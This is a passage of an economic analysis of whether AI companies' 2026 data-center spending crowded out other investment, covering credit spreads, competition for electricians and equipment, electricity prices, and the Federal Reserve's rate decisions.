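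Spreads have widened since Goldman's note appeared, so its estimate is probably too low for October. Between mid-June and 20 October, investment-grade spreads rose by 13 basis points and high-yield spreads by 67. By CreditSights' figures, there are roughly $9 trillion of investment-grade bonds and $1.4 trillion of high-yield bonds, so the average spread rose by about 0.2 percentage points. At most, if AI borrowing caused the entire rise, it reduced investment by about another $40 billion. If it caused a quarter of the rise, which is probably still too high given how much of the high-yield increase came from CCC bonds, Goldman's estimate would double to 0.1 percentage points and $20 billion of lost investment.

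An effect of 0.5 points would have to come largely from Treasury yields. Adding the whole rise in spreads to Goldman's original estimate gives only 0.25 points. To reach 0.5, AI would also have to have caused around half of the rise in the ten-year Treasury yield between late August and mid-October, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates and oil was expensive.

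## Competition for workers, power and budgets, and the Federal Reserve's response

AI companies' spending could have held back housing and factories in 2026 and made loans more expensive even if the companies had sold no bonds. If competition for workers, equipment and power raises prices across the economy, the Federal Reserve may keep interest rates higher than it otherwise would. The patterns in Krugman's charts and the rise in yields could therefore be real even if AI borrowing caused neither.

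Neil Dutta made an early version of this argument in August 2025, before most of the big bond sales. According to *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025), he warned that utility bills were rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast with room for giant data centers, and that building the centers could come at the expense of homes.

### Builders and technology budgets

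The Goldman economists Rindels and Mericle, who put the effect on borrowing costs at only 0.05 percentage points, also found two kinds of displacement that don't involve lending. One is in construction. Axios reports that contractors' gross margins (the share of revenue left after a job's direct costs) are more than twice as high on data centers as on non-tech projects, and that this has pulled workers and equipment away from other building.

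An invented example shows how much this could matter. A contractor has a crew that can do $10 million of work a year. The contractor makes a profit of $1 million (10 percent) if the crew builds warehouses and $2.2 million (22 percent) if it builds data centers. To hire the crew, a company that wants a warehouse has to match the profit on data centers, which raises the price from $10 million to $11.2 million. If that company pays 6 percent a year for its funds and the building loses 3 percent of its value each year, the higher price adds as much to its annual costs as a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in its interest rate, which is more than 20 times the effect Goldman found on borrowing costs.

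Most builders surely face a smaller increase, because contractors can hire more people and many of their workers lack the special skills that data centers need. Data-center construction was also running at only $57 billion a year in early 2026, about 1 percent of all private fixed investment. It could cause a severe shortage of electricians in a region with several large projects, but it is very unlikely to cause a national shortage of builders.

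The other kind of displacement happens inside companies' technology budgets. AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text, so a customer's bill grows with use. Customers with large new bills may cut back on other software and equipment, and the hyperscalers have cut their other technology spending too. Rindels and Mericle think this matters little for GDP because it mostly shifts spending from one kind of technology to another.

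Switching from software licenses to AI services could make investment look weaker. In the national accounts, a software license that lasts for more than a year generally counts as investment, while a monthly bill for an AI service counts as a running cost. A company that makes this switch appears to be investing less even if it spends just as much on technology. Rindels and Mericle concluded that commentators often exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and how much other activity it crowds out.

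### Electricians, equipment and electricity

Some of the most direct evidence of displacement comes from Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Business owners in his district told him they were scaling back their plans because construction workers were too expensive and they could not get heating and cooling equipment (Pringle, 2026, *Chicago Fed’s Austan Goolsbee wants to get back to ‘old-school’ economics*). These are anecdotes from one part of the country, but they include the owners' reasons for cutting back, which cannot be read from a chart of investment, and the cost of loans was not among them.

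Judging by wages, the shortage seems confined to certain trades. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), several officials said that demand from the AI build-out had notably raised the pay of electricians, machinists and engineers. Across the whole economy, however, average hourly earnings rose 3.5 percent in the year to June, down from 3.9 percent a year earlier. Data centers also need power plants and transmission lines, which use many of the same workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May that Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said the data-center boom was becoming an energy crisis, which was really a labor crisis.

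Much of the money goes to chips rather than construction. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* puts spending in 2026 at $494 billion for computing equipment, $232 billion for data centers and $39 billion for power. The estimate starts from Nvidia's projected sales, so it includes projects outside the United States. By these figures, nearly two-thirds of the spending competes mainly with other chip buyers, such as car and phone makers. The rest competes with factory and home construction for workers and materials. Some Federal Reserve officials noted in July that chips and steel had become much more expensive.

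Electricity prices rose nearly 7 percent through December 2025, while overall inflation was 2.9 percent, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Fortune (2026). Utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion of rate increases in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount. Data centers are only one reason, along with an aging grid, extreme weather and more expensive natural gas.

Kay, Kilian and Taylor modeled the country's power plants and data centers individually in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026). They estimated that data centers would add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030 through electricity prices, or nearly twice that if wind and solar power grew more slowly than expected. The effect on national inflation is small, but a factory that uses a lot of power near several data centers could face a much larger one.

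Data centers may reduce other customers' bills in some cases. *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that demand for power peaks for only a few hours a year. A data center that cuts its use in those hours can run on spare capacity the rest of the time and help pay for the grid. In July, Rogelberg's *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (2026) reported that data centers had been lowering costs but that the size of the build-out threatened this trend. ITIF also notes that hyperscalers increasingly bring their own generators. This protects the grid, but each new generator still needs a turbine and electricians that another project could have used.

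### How AI spending can raise interest rates

A shortage in a few trades doesn't necessarily require the Federal Reserve to act. If electricians move from factories to data centers and total spending stays the same, some prices rise and others should rise more slowly. In early September, Goolsbee called this a "sector rebalance" and distinguished it from overheating across the whole economy. He thought the rebalance could soon turn into overheating.

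AI spending could raise borrowing costs for home buyers through the Federal Reserve's response to inflation. AI companies add to demand for goods and workers when the economy has little spare capacity, and rising share prices encourage households to spend more. If this pushes up inflation, the Federal Reserve may raise its policy rate or postpone a cut. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, mostly among people and companies outside AI.

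The last step matters because the Federal Reserve sets one policy rate for everyone. Suppose AI companies add 100 of spending, but the economy can produce only 40 more without extra inflation. The Federal Reserve then has to discourage 60 of spending. Suppose also that each percentage point added to the policy rate cuts spending outside AI by 50.

| Fall in AI spending for each point | Rate increase needed | Cut by AI companies | Cut by everyone else |
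|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 points | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 1.2 points | 0 | 60 |

If AI companies don't react to higher interest rates, rates rise twice as far as they would if those companies reacted like everyone else, and others bear the entire cut. In this example, that happens even if nobody issues a bond. The 100 excludes imported servers, which use no American capacity.

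According to Almazora (2026), in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*, Rindels and Mericle estimate that AI adds about 0.45 percentage points to core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Only about half of this reflects actual price increases, and the rest comes from measurement problems. They expect the total effect to peak at 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and fall to 0.1 a year later.

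The Taylor rule, a common rule of thumb, has a central bank raise its rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation. By that rule, the genuine half of Goldman's estimate would justify a policy rate about a third of a point higher than it would be without AI. A small business with a floating-rate loan would soon pay roughly that much more in interest. But if the effect lasted only two years, it would add 0.07 points to the average policy rate over ten years, so it would raise mortgage rates very little.

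AI demand could have raised the Federal Reserve's rate noticeably without explaining much of the rise in long-term rates, unless investors expect that demand to last for most of the decade. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed minutes*, similarly judges that the Federal Reserve's September rate increase probably played only a limited role in the rise in mortgage and other long-term rates.

### The Federal Reserve in 2026

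In January 2026, the Federal Reserve held its policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, though Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller voted to lower it by a quarter of a percentage point (Federal Reserve, 2026). The rate stayed at that level through the spring. The vote to hold was unanimous in June, but three officials dissented in July.

Officials' concern about AI grew over the same months. In June, many expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology and electricity, according to Newsquawk (2026). In July, several thought that AI had affected only certain consumer prices so far, while several others thought that it was already raising total demand or soon would.

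The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent on 16 September, its first increase in three years. Kevin Warsh, the chairman, gave three reasons, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*: a stronger economy, inflation above the 2 percent target, and geopolitical "hot spots". AI contributed to the economy's strength, but he did not list it as a reason. Other officials voted for the increase for different reasons. Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026) reports that some wanted to stop energy and other price shocks from spreading, others worried about inflation caused by strong demand, and a couple thought that the neutral rate had risen.

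By mid-October Goolsbee, who did not have a vote in 2026, had changed his assessment. He said prices were rising outside data centers and adjacent industries, and "this is starting to feel like aggregate overheating". At a meeting in Bangkok, Warsh named the surge in AI investment as one cause of higher inflation, according to *Fed chair Warsh says price stability is key* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

On 28 October the Federal Reserve nevertheless left the rate unchanged. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack dissented, preferring an increase (Rugaber 2026, *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*). Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in the year to September, up from 2.4 percent in February, just before the war with Iran. A few of those who supported the hold called it a close decision. According to CFi.CN, many officials first wanted to know more, including whether AI companies'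 demand would last and how the September rate increase was affecting the economy.

Almost all Federal Reserve officials expected to raise rates again. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, quotes the October minutes, in which several officials said that price pressure was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction." The vast majority also blamed energy prices. In mid-November Waller, who had wanted a cut in January, was leaning toward a quarter-point increase in December and thought a half-point increase was worth considering if inflation was high. Traders put the chance of a quarter-point increase at about 96 percent.

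Warsh has also argued that AI could eventually allow lower interest rates by making the economy more productive. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he discussed this and the risk of a fall in share prices in a speech on 16 November, but did not mention inflation. Goolsbee replies that companies build more and shareholders buy more as soon as they expect AI to make them richer, so demand rises years before supply.

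Officials' statements are therefore good evidence that AI made the Federal Reserve more willing to raise rates, particularly by October. But oil and tariffs were also pushing up prices, so the Fed might have raised rates even without AI.

### Who pays for higher rates

Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, thinks the Federal Reserve has almost no influence over oil prices or AI demand. To offset them, he said, it would have to create "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond. These are mainly households with mortgages, car loans and credit cards, and small businesses that need to borrow.

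The average 30-year mortgage rate reached 7.4 percent in early October, and Oxford Economics estimated that higher rates since January had made a home unaffordable for 5 million more Americans. Markets had pushed up mortgage rates before the Federal Reserve raised its own rate in September, so that increase can't have caused most of the rise. Investors may have been expecting the increase, though, partly because of AI.

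Credit conditions in July were more consistent with expensive credit than with scarce credit. Federal Reserve staff judged that financing was somewhat restrictive for many small businesses and households but easy for larger companies. Yet banks had relaxed their lending standards for four quarters in a row, and their standards for ordinary business loans were easier than the historical median. Standards for other kinds of loans were still fairly tight compared with the past two decades. If AI companies had been using up the money that banks could lend, banks should have been tightening their standards, but they were relaxing them. Small companies depend mostly on banks, so this is also some evidence against the spread channel for borrowers too small to sell bonds.

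### If hyperscalers paid for everything in cash

Imagining that the hyperscalers built the same data centers in 2026 without borrowing helps separate the explanations.

| | Supply of AI bonds | Workers, equipment and power | Higher policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect if hyperscalers paid in cash | Disappears | Unchanged | Much the same |
| Others who lose most | Companies selling similar bonds | Builders near data centers, including those with plenty of cash | Home buyers and small firms |
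| Early signs | Wider spreads, higher term premium | Higher construction bids, longer waits | Higher short-term rates |

If Amazon paid for construction without issuing 30-year bonds, contractors would still earn more on data centers, and the Federal Reserve would still worry about inflation. But investors would not have to absorb those bonds, which could otherwise raise other borrowers' spreads or the term premium.

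Paying cash for data centers instead of borrowing would remove the pressure from the bonds themselves, but investment in AI would still use up saving. In May Goldman Sachs found that AI spending was already squeezing the largest hyperscalers' share buybacks, according to the Miami Herald. If a company spends $100 on a data center instead of buying back shares, its shareholders have $100 less to lend to anyone else. If it borrows the $100 and still buys back the shares, shareholders can use the $100 they receive to buy the new bonds. Other borrowers have the same amount of saving left either way, but when the company borrows, somebody has to hold a long bond and bear its risk.

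Those who blame borrowing can reply that the experiment is circular, because the build-out would be smaller without debt. The hyperscalers' planned spending exceeds their operating cash flow, and companies like CoreWeave could build very little without lenders. Suppose the industry has 600 in cash to spend and borrows another 200. Debt then accounts for a quarter of the industry's demand for electricians, turbines and power, and for a similar share of the pressure it puts on the Federal Reserve, even if every other company can borrow as cheaply as before.

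This is a good reply, and it means tighter credit for AI companies could help other builders. But it doesn't show that lenders have run short of money, because the harm comes from what AI companies buy with the loans. Borrowing may also reduce that harm. Menzie Chinn argued on Econbrowser in July that AI investment had seemed almost immune to high interest rates while companies paid for it from their own cash flow, and that relying on bonds may make it more sensitive to them. If he is right, borrowing moves AI companies up the table of rate increases above, and other people have to cut back less.

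The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) record that the official who manages its market operations listed competition for capital from AI debt among the reasons market commentators gave for higher yields. But yields on two-year to ten-year Treasuries had all risen by about 35 basis points since the July meeting. AI companies sell many long bonds, so a glut should have raised ten-year yields more than two-year yields. An equal rise fits a change in the expected policy rate somewhat better.

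Local restrictions on data centers may soon provide evidence on whether competition for workers and equipment is holding back other building. Lichtenberg cites a count of 44 places where voters approved such restrictions in November. If contractors' prices fall there and other building picks up, that competition was probably holding it back. Cheaper credit would be an unlikely explanation for the pickup, because Treasury yields and credit spreads are the same in those places as in neighboring counties.
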